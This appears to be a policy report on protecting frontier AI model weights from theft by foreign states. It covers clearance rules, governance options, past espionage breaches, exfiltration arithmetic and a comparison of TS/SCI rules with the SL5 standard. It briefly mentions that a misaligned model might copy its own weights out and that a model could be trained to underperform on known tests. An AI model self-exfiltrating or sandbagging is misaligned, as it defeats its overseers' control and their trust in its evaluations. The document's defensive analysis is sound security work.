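A patient spy can wait until a model is released and steal the weights then. This matters little for most models, because the secret has lost much of its value by that point, but it matters a great deal for a model that can find flaws in classified systems, since a stolen copy has none of the filters that made the release acceptable. A company could keep such a model secured and sell a smaller one trained on its answers, a method called distillation. A thief would then get only the smaller model, though the company would first have to test what that model can do after retraining.

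A second arrangement is to serve the most capable models from a few hardened sites and everything else from ordinary ones. The distance to users would add little delay. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to cover 8,000 kilometers of optical fiber, so a user in London who queries a site in Texas waits perhaps a tenth of a second longer for an answer that takes several seconds. Finding enough power and chips at a few sites is a bigger problem than distance. Cloud partners would also lose the chance to sell the best models from their own buildings, and some foreign banks and governments insist that their data stay in their own country.

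Concentrating the service in fewer sites also lets an intruder at any one of them steal the weights faster. If five sites share the 2 terabytes of daily answers, each sends out about 37 megabits per second. An intruder who controlled one site's whole link could take a 4-bit copy in about 30 hours. With 100 sites, the same theft would take 25 days, but the company would have 20 times as many places to defend. Fewer sites are still the better choice if the company uses the savings to watch each gateway closely and rerun a sample of its answers.

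The third arrangement, which gives every site the same protection, is the closest to how the government treats its own secrets and the least workable for a public service. If repairs at a 5,000-rack site keep seven SenL-5 escorts busy, 100 such sites would need 700. Giving that many people access to the machines would undermine the need-to-know rule that the arrangement is supposed to enforce. Local police could still get to the sites abroad. None of the sites could have the air gap, because each has to handle requests from the public.

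A developer would probably do best to combine the first two. It would isolate each model before release, then serve any model whose theft would be dangerous from a few hardened sites and protect the rest with ordinary commercial security. The hardened sites could start with today's chips, as long as the company controls the whole building and doesn't rely on confidential computing to stop a technician with a probe.

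## Who would inspect and approve an AI developer's security?

The US government inspects and approves companies that hold its secrets, but this process doesn't cover a company's own unclassified models, and a developer can't volunteer for it. The SL5 Standard instead has the company's own security chief approve the site, though it treats the value of that approval as uncertain. The government would need a new law to bring in an outside inspector with real power, or a contract that the developer wants badly enough to accept inspections.

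### How a company gets a facility clearance

The rules for contractors are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR 117). Before a company can see classified information, the responsible agency must grant it an "entity eligibility determination", usually called a facility clearance, although it is a judgment about the company rather than a building.

A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for clearance, and the company can't apply for itself, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. It must also be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct.

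The company then names three officials, who all need personal clearances at the company's level. A senior manager is accountable for the site and can't delegate that accountability. A facility security officer runs security from day to day, and a third official runs the insider-threat program. Directors, large shareholders and others with influence over the company must either get clearances too or be formally excluded. The board excludes someone by resolving, in wording set out in eCFR's *Procedures*, that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which they could harm classified work. A board could truthfully say this about a passive investor, but could hardly say it about a founder who runs the company. If that founder is a foreign citizen, they normally can't get a clearance either, so the company would struggle to meet this requirement.

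Even if an AI developer has a facility clearance and cleared managers, the agency must separately approve its ability to safeguard classified information before it can keep a classified model on its premises. If the information includes SCI, an accrediting official must approve the SCIF, and an authorizing official must approve the computer systems.

DCSA, the agency that conducts most background investigations, also inspects most contractors. Its inspectors usually give notice but can arrive unannounced, and they may examine every area and container the contractor controls. The contractor must also inspect itself at least once a year and keep the report for DCSA. Its senior manager certifies in writing that the contractor has corrected the problems it found.

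A company that finds a rule impractical can request a waiver. It has to explain why, offer an alternative and propose how long the waiver should last. It can't depart from the rule until the agency agrees. An AI data center would probably use this procedure often.

### Foreign owners and lenders

DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. Power that a foreign government could use in the future counts as well. The company discloses its foreign ties on a standard form, and DCSA decides whether they matter and what to do about them. The usual remedies depend on how much power the foreign owner has, as eCFR sets out:

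| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can keep the shareholder away from classified information, and renews this every year |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director |
| Control of the company | A special security agreement, which lets the owner have a minority of the board but no unauthorized access |
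| Control of the company, with stronger separation | A voting trust or proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares independently |

Under a special security agreement, the company normally can't receive Top Secret or SCI information until the government determines that access is consistent with national security. For SCI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has to agree. A voting trust or proxy agreement avoids this step, but the owner gives up nearly all say in running the company.

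All of these agreements except the simple board resolution require the board to have a permanent security committee, and DCSA meets with that committee at least once a year. The company also needs a technology control plan for foreign employees and visitors, and a plan for separating its networks from the owner's.

Public shareholders are unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Large defense contractors have them too, and thousands of small foreign shareholders can't direct a company. A listed developer would mainly need to watch for one foreign investor building up a large stake.

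Private financing poses more difficulty. A developer that needs billions of dollars for chips may turn to a foreign state's investment fund, which may want a board seat in return. DCSA can also object to loans and to dependence on foreign income. Possible remedies include ending a loan agreement or reducing foreign income, but a company with customers worldwide would have to give up sales to reduce its foreign income. DCSA would more likely have such a company separate its classified work from the rest of the business.

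### Where a frontier developer would get stuck

The main obstacle is getting a sponsor, because most of a developer's work doesn't require classified information. An agency could sponsor the company to run a model on a secret network, but DCSA would inspect only that work, not the original weights, which would stay in a commercial data center. Even the government's own Controlled Unclassified Information falls outside these security rules, although inspectors can check it during the same visit if a classified contract calls for it.

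A developer could put its government business in a subsidiary. DCSA processes parent and subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance. If the parent doesn't need one, the company that trains the models could remain uncleared while its subsidiary passes every inspection. If the government contract ends, DCSA can terminate the clearance because the company no longer needs it.

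Contractors may not use a facility clearance in advertising. The rule is sensible for AI companies, because customers could easily mistake a clearance for proof that the company's commercial models are secure.

Part of the system may soon cover more companies. On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed that many contractors doing unclassified work disclose their owners and foreign ties to DCSA, and reduce any resulting risks where necessary, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). The rule could apply to a developer selling ordinary AI services to the Pentagon. The government would learn who has influence over the developer, but not whether a thief could copy the weights.

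### Letting the company approve itself

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the need for a sponsor by making the company's chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. One employee could therefore both write the construction security plan and approve it, although ICD 705 reserves that approval for a government official. The company also sets the capability threshold, so it decides both which models the standard applies to and whether it has met the standard.

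One advantage of self-certification is that the company's security chief knows the systems better than any outside inspector and can act immediately. Another is that the company doesn't have to show its most valuable secrets to outsiders. But a security chief who refuses to approve a new site may delay a model that the chief executive has promised to investors. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

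A certificate is only informative if badly protected sites usually fail to get one. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of sites have a serious weakness, and company security chiefs approve 95 percent of the sound sites and 80 percent of the weak ones. About 22 percent of the approved sites would still be weak, barely below the 25 percent among all sites. If an outside inspector approved the same share of sound sites but only 20 percent of the weak ones, the figure would fall to about 7 percent. To make the certificate informative, an outside inspector has to reject far more of the weak sites than the security chiefs do in this example.

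Contractors that hold classified information also certify their own security every year, but they know DCSA will read the report and check the site. An AI company could get part of the benefit of this review by hiring an outside auditor who reports to the board, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too strict.

### RAND's four approaches

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for an arrangement that would suit AI developers. They examined seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. RAND paid for the work with gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, and says that donors did not influence the findings.

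The study found that successful regimes need a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. The SL5 draft has detailed requirements but no outside organization to check or enforce them, so by this test it is only part of a regime.

Mitch and colleagues describe three possible regimes for AI and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation:

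- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register them, submit security plans, and face inspections and government penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. The institute could penalize companies or suspend their operations.
- **Authorization for federal use.** Developers that want to sell to the government would have to pass a third-party audit, under an extension of the FedRAMP program for cloud services. They could lose their authorization if their security slipped.
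- **Industry certification.** An industry consortium would set the standards, require outside audits and publish a list of certified companies. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would choose their own security measures. The government could help write standards, share intelligence, and give companies access to its penetration testers and vetting programs.

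The study rates each approach on the security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how well it limits the burden on industry. The table reverses the last rating, so "heavy" means a large burden.

| Approach | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
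| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgments about arrangements that nobody has tried on AI companies. Industry certification and self-regulation get the same rating for burden, although certification requires audits and self-regulation requires nothing. The high security rating for government enforcement depends on the government hiring enough inspectors who understand AI clusters, and AI companies would compete for the same people.

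Still, the order of the ratings is convincing. Of the four approaches, only government enforcement covers every high-risk developer, including those that don't want federal contracts or a certificate. It is also the only one whose proposed requirements explicitly aim to stop foreign states, which is also the aim of protection equivalent to TS/SCI. Mitch and colleagues don't name a best option. They say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think AI is and how much they trust the market to deal with the danger.

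### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the government would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would then decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

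An earlier draft of the executive order set the access period at 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the reduction as a compromise between officials worried about national security and others opposed to regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early draft that would have made participation mandatory. The final order expressly gives no authority to require licensing or approval of new models.

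This arrangement checks what a model can do, but not how well the developer guards it. The order requires appropriate cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when the government gets access to a model, but its section on frontier models sets no security standard for the developer's own buildings, networks or staff. A developer could hand over a dangerous model for testing and leave another copy on a poorly protected server.

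The government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The framework may contain security requirements, but smaller developers that haven't seen it can't prepare for them.

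Keeping the test itself secret is easier to defend, because a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA might help an attacker, and a developer could train its model to do badly on known questions. But secrecy also means that few people can catch the NSA's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether each model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. That would make them good candidates to inspect the companies' security as well.

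### What Congress has passed

Congress has acted more directly through the Pentagon's purchasing. Section 1513 of the enacted defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will cover model weights, source code and training methods. The most capable systems will need protections in line with those for national security systems. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its program for assessing contractors' security.

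This is close to RAND's second approach, and it could bring an assessor into a developer's commercial data center. What it covers will depend on what counts as AI "acquired" by the Pentagon. If the department buys a subscription to a commercial model, a broad reading would cover the original weights, since they are a component of what it bought. A narrow reading would cover only copies the developer runs for the department, not those in its commercial data centers.

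Congress had still not finished the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 in the fall of 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a vote to begin debate failed in the Senate on July 14 and that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on July 22. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version.

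The House bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the version that left the House committee in June also had a framework for approving and deploying AI models more quickly on the department's own platforms. Both provisions concern the department's use of AI, so neither would do much to protect weights in a developer's own data center.

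### What only the government can supply

A private auditor can check locks, logs and access lists, but only the government can provide some kinds of protection. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security, first in structured interviews and then in a workshop. The participants ranked the priorities, and specialists then wrote the detailed sections.

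The participants ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance. It would set out clear policies to discourage foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. A company can make theft harder but can't impose sanctions on a country or expel its diplomats. Better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory, or which equipment it has learned to break into. Without that information, the laboratory may spend money defending against the wrong attack.

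The paper also calls for public investment in security measures that a company can't justify commercially. This is a reasonable use of public money if a theft would harm the whole country, because the company would bear only part of the loss and so would tend to spend too little on preventing it.

Some of the paper's recommendations would benefit its authors. Three authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories and governments. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors disclose all this, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favored these companies.

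The conflict of interest matters most for the recommendations closest to what Irregular sells. Specifications for top-tier security testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Both may well be good ideas, and Mitch and colleagues also favor audits, but their rankings deserve some caution. The conflict matters less for the recommendations on deterrence and shared intelligence, which Irregular can't sell.

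An AI company can receive classified intelligence only if it has cleared employees and an approved place for them to read it, which brings back the problem of finding a sponsor. The contractor rules already make separate provision for the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program at the Department of Homeland Security, which lets the government share classified information with private companies that run critical infrastructure. A similar program for AI developers would let a few cleared employees receive warnings without anyone having to create a classified contract for the purpose.

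### The fear of state control

The argument for government inspection is that companies under competitive pressure will skimp on security, and that outsiders can't see when they do. According to Mitch and colleagues, the bodies that set up the seven existing regimes did so because they believed the market alone would not produce adequate security. A thief can use a stolen model against people who never dealt with the company and have no way to demand better protection.

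The argument against giving officials power over security is that they could use it for other purposes. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that giving the government a say in who gets early access to models could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June 2026. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that some critics of Executive Order 14409 see it as a stepping stone to stricter regulation, while others consider it too weak for the threat.

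Extending the existing clearance system to AI weights without changes would make this fear worse. DCSA is part of the Defense Department, which is also a major customer for AI, so a company that refused the department's terms of use could face the department's inspectors. The FOCI rules let the government impose any restriction it thinks necessary to protect classified information, and the decision to grant a clearance rests largely on the agency's judgment. This discretion is easier to accept when the information belongs to the government. A contractor that loses its clearance must return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed, but an AI company subject to the same rule could lose its own product.

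A law on protecting weights could reduce the danger by assigning inspections to an agency that doesn't buy AI, or to independent assessors whom the company can't hire or fire. It could make the security requirements public and keep only the details of attacks secret. Inspectors would need authority to make a company move weights off an insecure system immediately, because waiting for a court could give a thief time to copy them. But the law could require a quick appeal to a judge, and forbid inspectors from demanding changes to what the model will do or whom the company will serve. A determined administration could still pressure a company by other means, as the export directive of June 2026 showed, but these rules would make security inspections a poor way to do it.

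## Would Top Secret and SCI protection stop a determined state?

Top Secret and SCI protection would probably not stop a state that made stealing one particular model a top priority. The rules are good at keeping out intruders and eavesdroppers but weaker against unknown software flaws, altered hardware and attacks through the model itself. People with clearances have also repeatedly taken secrets out of secure buildings. Still, the rules would make a theft slower and more expensive, and that delay matters a lot when the stolen file loses value every month.

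### The attacker that SL5 assumes

The assumed attacker at SL5 is a team of up to about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known. They spend years and as much as $1 billion on this one target. They also start with infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, and they can rely on legal cover and tapped communications networks. The team has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of the SL4 attacker. RAND thinks the leading states can run more than 100 SL4-sized operations a year, but only a handful at the SL5 level.

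Over four years, $1 billion comes to $250,000 a year for each of 1,000 people. That would not go far if they had to develop every tool from scratch, but states keep stocks of hacking tools and use them against many targets, so each additional attack costs much less than the tools cost to develop. A company that estimates its safety from the market price of a software exploit will therefore overestimate how safe it is.

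The attacker can also use several methods at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes hackers probing the network while intelligence officers recruit staff, a logistics team tampers with hardware on its way to the site, and specialists measure the building's power use and radio emissions.

### Which attacks the rules address

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and found evidence that attackers have already used most of them. It does not assess how well the TS/SCI rules protect against each category, but the rules suggest the following.

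| Category | Methods | How well TS/SCI rules address it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to systems | 7 | Well, short of an armed or military seizure |
| Isolated networks, emissions and wiretaps | 3 | Well against eavesdropping; less well against unintended connections |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Partly, through vetting, reporting duties and need-to-know |
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 4 | Partly, because a password is of little use without access to the network |
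| Weaknesses in the access control system | 4 | Partly, through government-approved encryption |
| Ways around the main security system | 3 | Partly, through inspections and control of copies |
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Little against flaws that nobody has reported |
| Supply chain | 3 | Little at domestic sites |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Hardly at all |

Good protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because the attacker can choose where to attack. Isolation can partly make up for gaps elsewhere, since an intruder still has to get the weights out.

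RAND also asked experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method. They gave an SL5 attacker more than an 80 percent chance with each of the five human intelligence methods, and an SL4 attacker a 40 to 60 percent chance of placing a spy among a company's job candidates. These estimates assume an ordinary technology company with basic security, so the chances against a TS/SCI-equivalent site should be lower, but nobody has estimated how much lower.

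The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about spies, break-ins, emissions and supply chains. The TS/SCI rules mainly guard against the first three, so it is hard to say how much security a company gets by adopting the rules.

The AI-specific category is the newest and has no counterpart in the rules for documents. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo told the publication that cryptographers have decades of evidence that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but that no similar evidence exists for model weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, which they treat as a kind of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specific to that threat, though many of its defenses against states would also help.

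### Six breaches of government secrets

The government has used these rules for decades, and official investigations have explained some of the worst failures.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor, spied for Moscow on and off from November 1979 until February 2001, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). He exposed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. Need-to-know rules should have kept him out of cases that weren't his. But a commission led by William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, found that weak controls let him reach case files "freely and without detection", according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002).

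The FBI also ignored warnings. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found an unexplained $5,000 in a drawer, but a supervisor dismissed the report, according to Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*. Two years later Hanssen hacked into an FBI computer to read Soviet files. *Probe faults FBI for failing to catch spy Robert Hanssen* (Anderson, 2003) reports that the inspector general blamed poor oversight, including "an almost blind trust" in the bureau's own agents, more than any great skill of Hanssen's. Moscow paid him about $1.4 million in all, a tiny fraction of the SL5 attacker's budget.

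In 2009 and 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from the Secret-level network SIPRNet onto rewritable discs. The Pentagon had banned USB drives in 2008 after a malware infection, but units in the field still used discs to move files between networks. After a review, the Pentagon blamed this reliance on removable media and a limited ability to spot unusual activity on classified networks. It then disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet computers, but left it enabled on about 12 percent because some units needed it.

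**Edward Snowden**, a contractor who administered NSA computers in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents, according to a 2016 review by the House intelligence committee. The need-to-know rule covered all of them, but his administrator privileges let him search far beyond his own work. The committee also concluded that he got colleagues' credentials by misleading them, which he denies.

Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency began monitoring staff for abnormal behavior and requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks. But a 2016 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, three years after the leaks, found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not consistently secure its server racks.

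**The CIA's "Vault 7" files.** In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's hacking tools from an internal network with no internet connection. WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017 under the name "Vault 7", and a jury convicted Schulte in 2022. A CIA task force found that most of the sensitive tools weren't in compartments, users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable media. Rules for secret systems normally require all three protections, but the unit had put building tools ahead of securing them.

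This case most closely resembles a theft of weights, because it involved large digital files on an isolated network run by the engineers who built them. The task force could say only that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 17 times the size of a trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, so a file's size offers little protection if nobody controls the drives.

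In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background investigations, discovered that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. US officials have linked the hackers to China. Federal policy already required staff to log in with a smart card as well as a password, and required every system to have a current security authorization. The agency had not enforced the smart-card rule, and the intruders got in with a contractor's credentials, according to a House oversight committee report. Its inspector general had warned in 2014 that 11 major systems had no valid authorization.

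These computers were unclassified, so the TS/SCI rules did not cover them, even though their files listed the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of people who guard secrets. If an AI company collects similar questionnaires from its weight custodians, a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to approach. The company should protect the questionnaires nearly as well as the weights.

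Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents in online chat groups until his arrest in April 2023. He had a TS/SCI clearance so that he could maintain the network, but his job didn't require reading the intelligence on it. The Air Force inspector general found that colleagues had caught him looking at intelligence more than once, and that some withheld the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. Small night crews also worked without a supervisor, and nobody checked what they printed.

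Five of these six people and groups had valid clearances, and in every case an existing rule would have prevented or limited the loss if people had followed it. These were arguably failures of enforcement, but they will keep happening in any system that depends on thousands of busy people reporting their friends and questioning their administrators, including at an AI company that copies the rules. Technical limits depend less on daily discipline. Manning, Snowden and Schulte all copied files in bulk, which a hardware limit on outbound data and locked-down drives would have made much harder. Such limits would have done less against Hanssen, who could do great damage by passing on a few names.

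### Why known breaches give no failure rate

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that the rules usually fail, or, since there are only a few famous cases in several decades, that they usually work. Neither conclusion follows. If D is the number of thefts that somebody detected, U the number that nobody detected, and S the number of attempts that the rules stopped, the failure rate is

(D + U) / (D + U + S)

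The public knows about some of the detected thefts (D) and almost nothing about the undetected thefts (U) or the stopped attempts (S). Suppose 20 thefts were detected. If the rules stopped another 980 attempts and no theft went unnoticed, the failure rate is 2 percent. If they stopped 100 attempts and 80 thefts went unnoticed, it is 50 percent. The formula also leaves out everyone the rules deterred from trying.

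The known cases are also a biased sample. Most people learned of the thefts by Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira because the stolen secrets appeared in public, which a spy working for a state tries to avoid. The CIA task force admitted that if Schulte's files had gone quietly to a foreign state, the agency might still not know about the loss. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

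The same uncertainty came up in November 2026, when the NSA's internal Top Secret network went down. Officials blamed a software update, and Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thought that was the likely cause. But he said that if Chinese hackers were in the network, they might "sit there quietly and you'll never know they're there", according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

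### What Mythos found in classified systems

In June 2026 the public got a rare look at a test of classified systems, although accounts of it differ. Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing on June 11 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to AP. Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source.

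An anonymous US official gave AP a more limited account on June 23. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. That did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the AP report.

Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's words in The Economist, wrote that it would be a mistake to read them literally and that he should have added caveats when quoting them. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Social media posts had wrongly described the test as a real break-in at the NSA. Separately, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote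 to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

The official's account is safer to rely on, and it still shows that accreditation does not prove a system is secure. Systems that had passed the government's approval process had flaws that a model could find in hours. But it is not public whether the testers started inside the classified networks. If they did, the test did not cover the air gap, which a foreign attacker would still have had to get past.

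If the letter's signatories are right that other models are nearly as good, states can already search for software flaws in much the same way. RAND defined its SL5 attacker by counting human experts, but a thousand experts with such a model can examine much more software than they could in 2024, when RAND wrote that definition.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they then have to fix them. On October 21, 2026, US agencies urged organizations to patch two serious flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a common programming language for websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traces the November outage at the NSA to that patching. Even a network closed to the public can run the same software as the rest of the internet and have the same flaws.

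### One complete copy, or part of one

Weights are easier to protect than documents in some ways and harder in others. The main disadvantage for the defender is that a thief needs only one complete copy and can take it from the least secure site. Suppose a company keeps a model at 20 sites, each with a 2 percent chance of a successful theft in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one site is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent.

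An AI company's main advantage over an intelligence agency is that part of a model may be worth very little. A thief who takes a tenth of a model's weights usually can't run it, because each layer of calculations needs the results of the one before. Exceptions include models built from specialized parts, and a thief with enough chips might train replacements for missing pieces. But interrupting a theft halfway can be close to a complete success for an AI company, whereas the CIA would still suffer a serious loss because the thief could read the reports already taken.

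Slowing the copying down therefore gives the defender more chances to notice. If copying takes T days and the company has a probability q of detecting it on any one day, the thief finishes with probability

P = (1 − q)^T

If the daily chance of detection is 2 percent, a thief who needs one day succeeds 98 percent of the time. At 1 megabit per second, a 4-bit copy of a trillion-weight model takes 46 days to steal, and the chance of finishing falls to 39 percent. The full 16-bit file takes 185 days, and the chance of finishing is about 2 percent. These figures assume that each day's chance of detection is independent. If the thief has found a method that the monitoring can't detect, the delay only postpones the loss.

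RAND suggests a much slower rate from SL4 up, where all continuous connections together might be limited to sending out 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though it says the right figure needs more research. At that rate, stealing a 4-bit copy would take five years and stealing a copy a tenth of the original size would take two, by which time almost any model would be obsolete.

### The objection that nothing would work

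Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Their argument is strong. The weights have to be in use, so they can't be locked in a safe. The attacker has years to find one way in, while the defender has to close every one, including many it doesn't know about. Measures strict enough to work might also stop the company from functioning, in which case it will probably adopt something weaker and claim it is equivalent. On this view, the company and the government should spend more on preparing for theft, for example by fixing the software that a stolen model could attack.

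RAND partly concedes this, saying only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" stop such attackers. It also considers it infeasible, for now, to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice.

But security can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Each state can mount only a few operations of this size, so a company that forces its attacker to use one is protected from attackers who can't, and draws resources away from other targets. An attacker who uses a secret software flaw also risks exposing it and losing its use in other operations. And if stealing a model takes two years and hundreds of millions of dollars, a state with enough chips may prefer to train its own, or to train one on the answers of a rival's model.

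The value of delay depends on the model. Delaying a theft by a year removes most of the harm if freely downloadable models catch up within about eight months. The benefit would be smaller for an unreleased model that was rapidly automating AI research, because the developer's lead might be growing and even an old copy could help a rival catch up. A developer with such a model has the most reason both to pay for strict security and to plan for its failure.

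### TS/SCI compared with SL5

TS/SCI-equivalent protection is only one item on RAND's SL5 list. The table compares the TS/SCI rules with the list's other items, including those carried over from lower levels, and with the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Control | TS/SCI rules | SL5 | TS/SCI compared with SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls, locks and alarms | SCIF standards, with guards who respond to alarms | The same standards, plus several armed guards at all times and vestibules at every entrance | Falls short |
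| Emissions | Shielding where a specialist finds it necessary | Shielding around the Red Zone and racks, plus noise and time delays on external connections | Falls short |
| Staff vetting | Federal investigation, with access to intelligence files | A reliability program or private Sensitivity Levels | Exceeds |
| Need-to-know | Compartments with access lists | Few people with direct access, through restricted interfaces | Roughly matches |
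| Working alone | Two people for certain tasks | Nobody alone with the systems | Falls short |
| Network isolation | Separate networks that link many offices | Weights on a completely isolated network or in special hardware | Falls short |
| Outbound data | Gateways that check content | Hardware limits on volume as well as review | Falls short |
| Software and hardware | Approved products and a tailored list of controls | Only extremely trusted suppliers, with mathematical proofs that key hardware works correctly | Falls short |
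| Attacks through the model | No specific rules | Measures against timing attacks and extraction | Falls short |
| Outside approval | Government accreditation and inspection | Not required by RAND; the company approves itself in the draft | Exceeds |
| Legal deterrence | Criminal penalties for disclosing secrets | Contracts and ordinary law | Exceeds, but only for information that is actually classified |

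RAND also differs from the TS/SCI rules in its eight independent layers. The TS/SCI rules give credit for layers of protection around a room, but a fence, a guard and a lock may all fail to stop the same cleared insider. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the company believes it would hold after every other layer had failed, and testers have to attack each one separately. If each of eight layers had a 50 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, an attacker would get through all of them about 0.4 percent of the time. If there were also a 5 percent chance that one corrupt administrator could defeat all eight, the total risk would be above 5 percent, and adding more layers would barely reduce it.

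TS/SCI falls short of SL5 mostly on technical controls. A company can buy or build many of these without the government's permission, though some depend on chipmakers. TS/SCI exceeds SL5 in vetting, outside approval and criminal law, which a company can't fully reproduce on its own. A developer that copied only the parts of the TS/SCI rules available to it would therefore have secure rooms and careful records, but not the government's investigators or the limits on data that make a stolen clearance or a bribed custodian less useful.

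## How close are AI developers to this standard, and what would reaching it cost?

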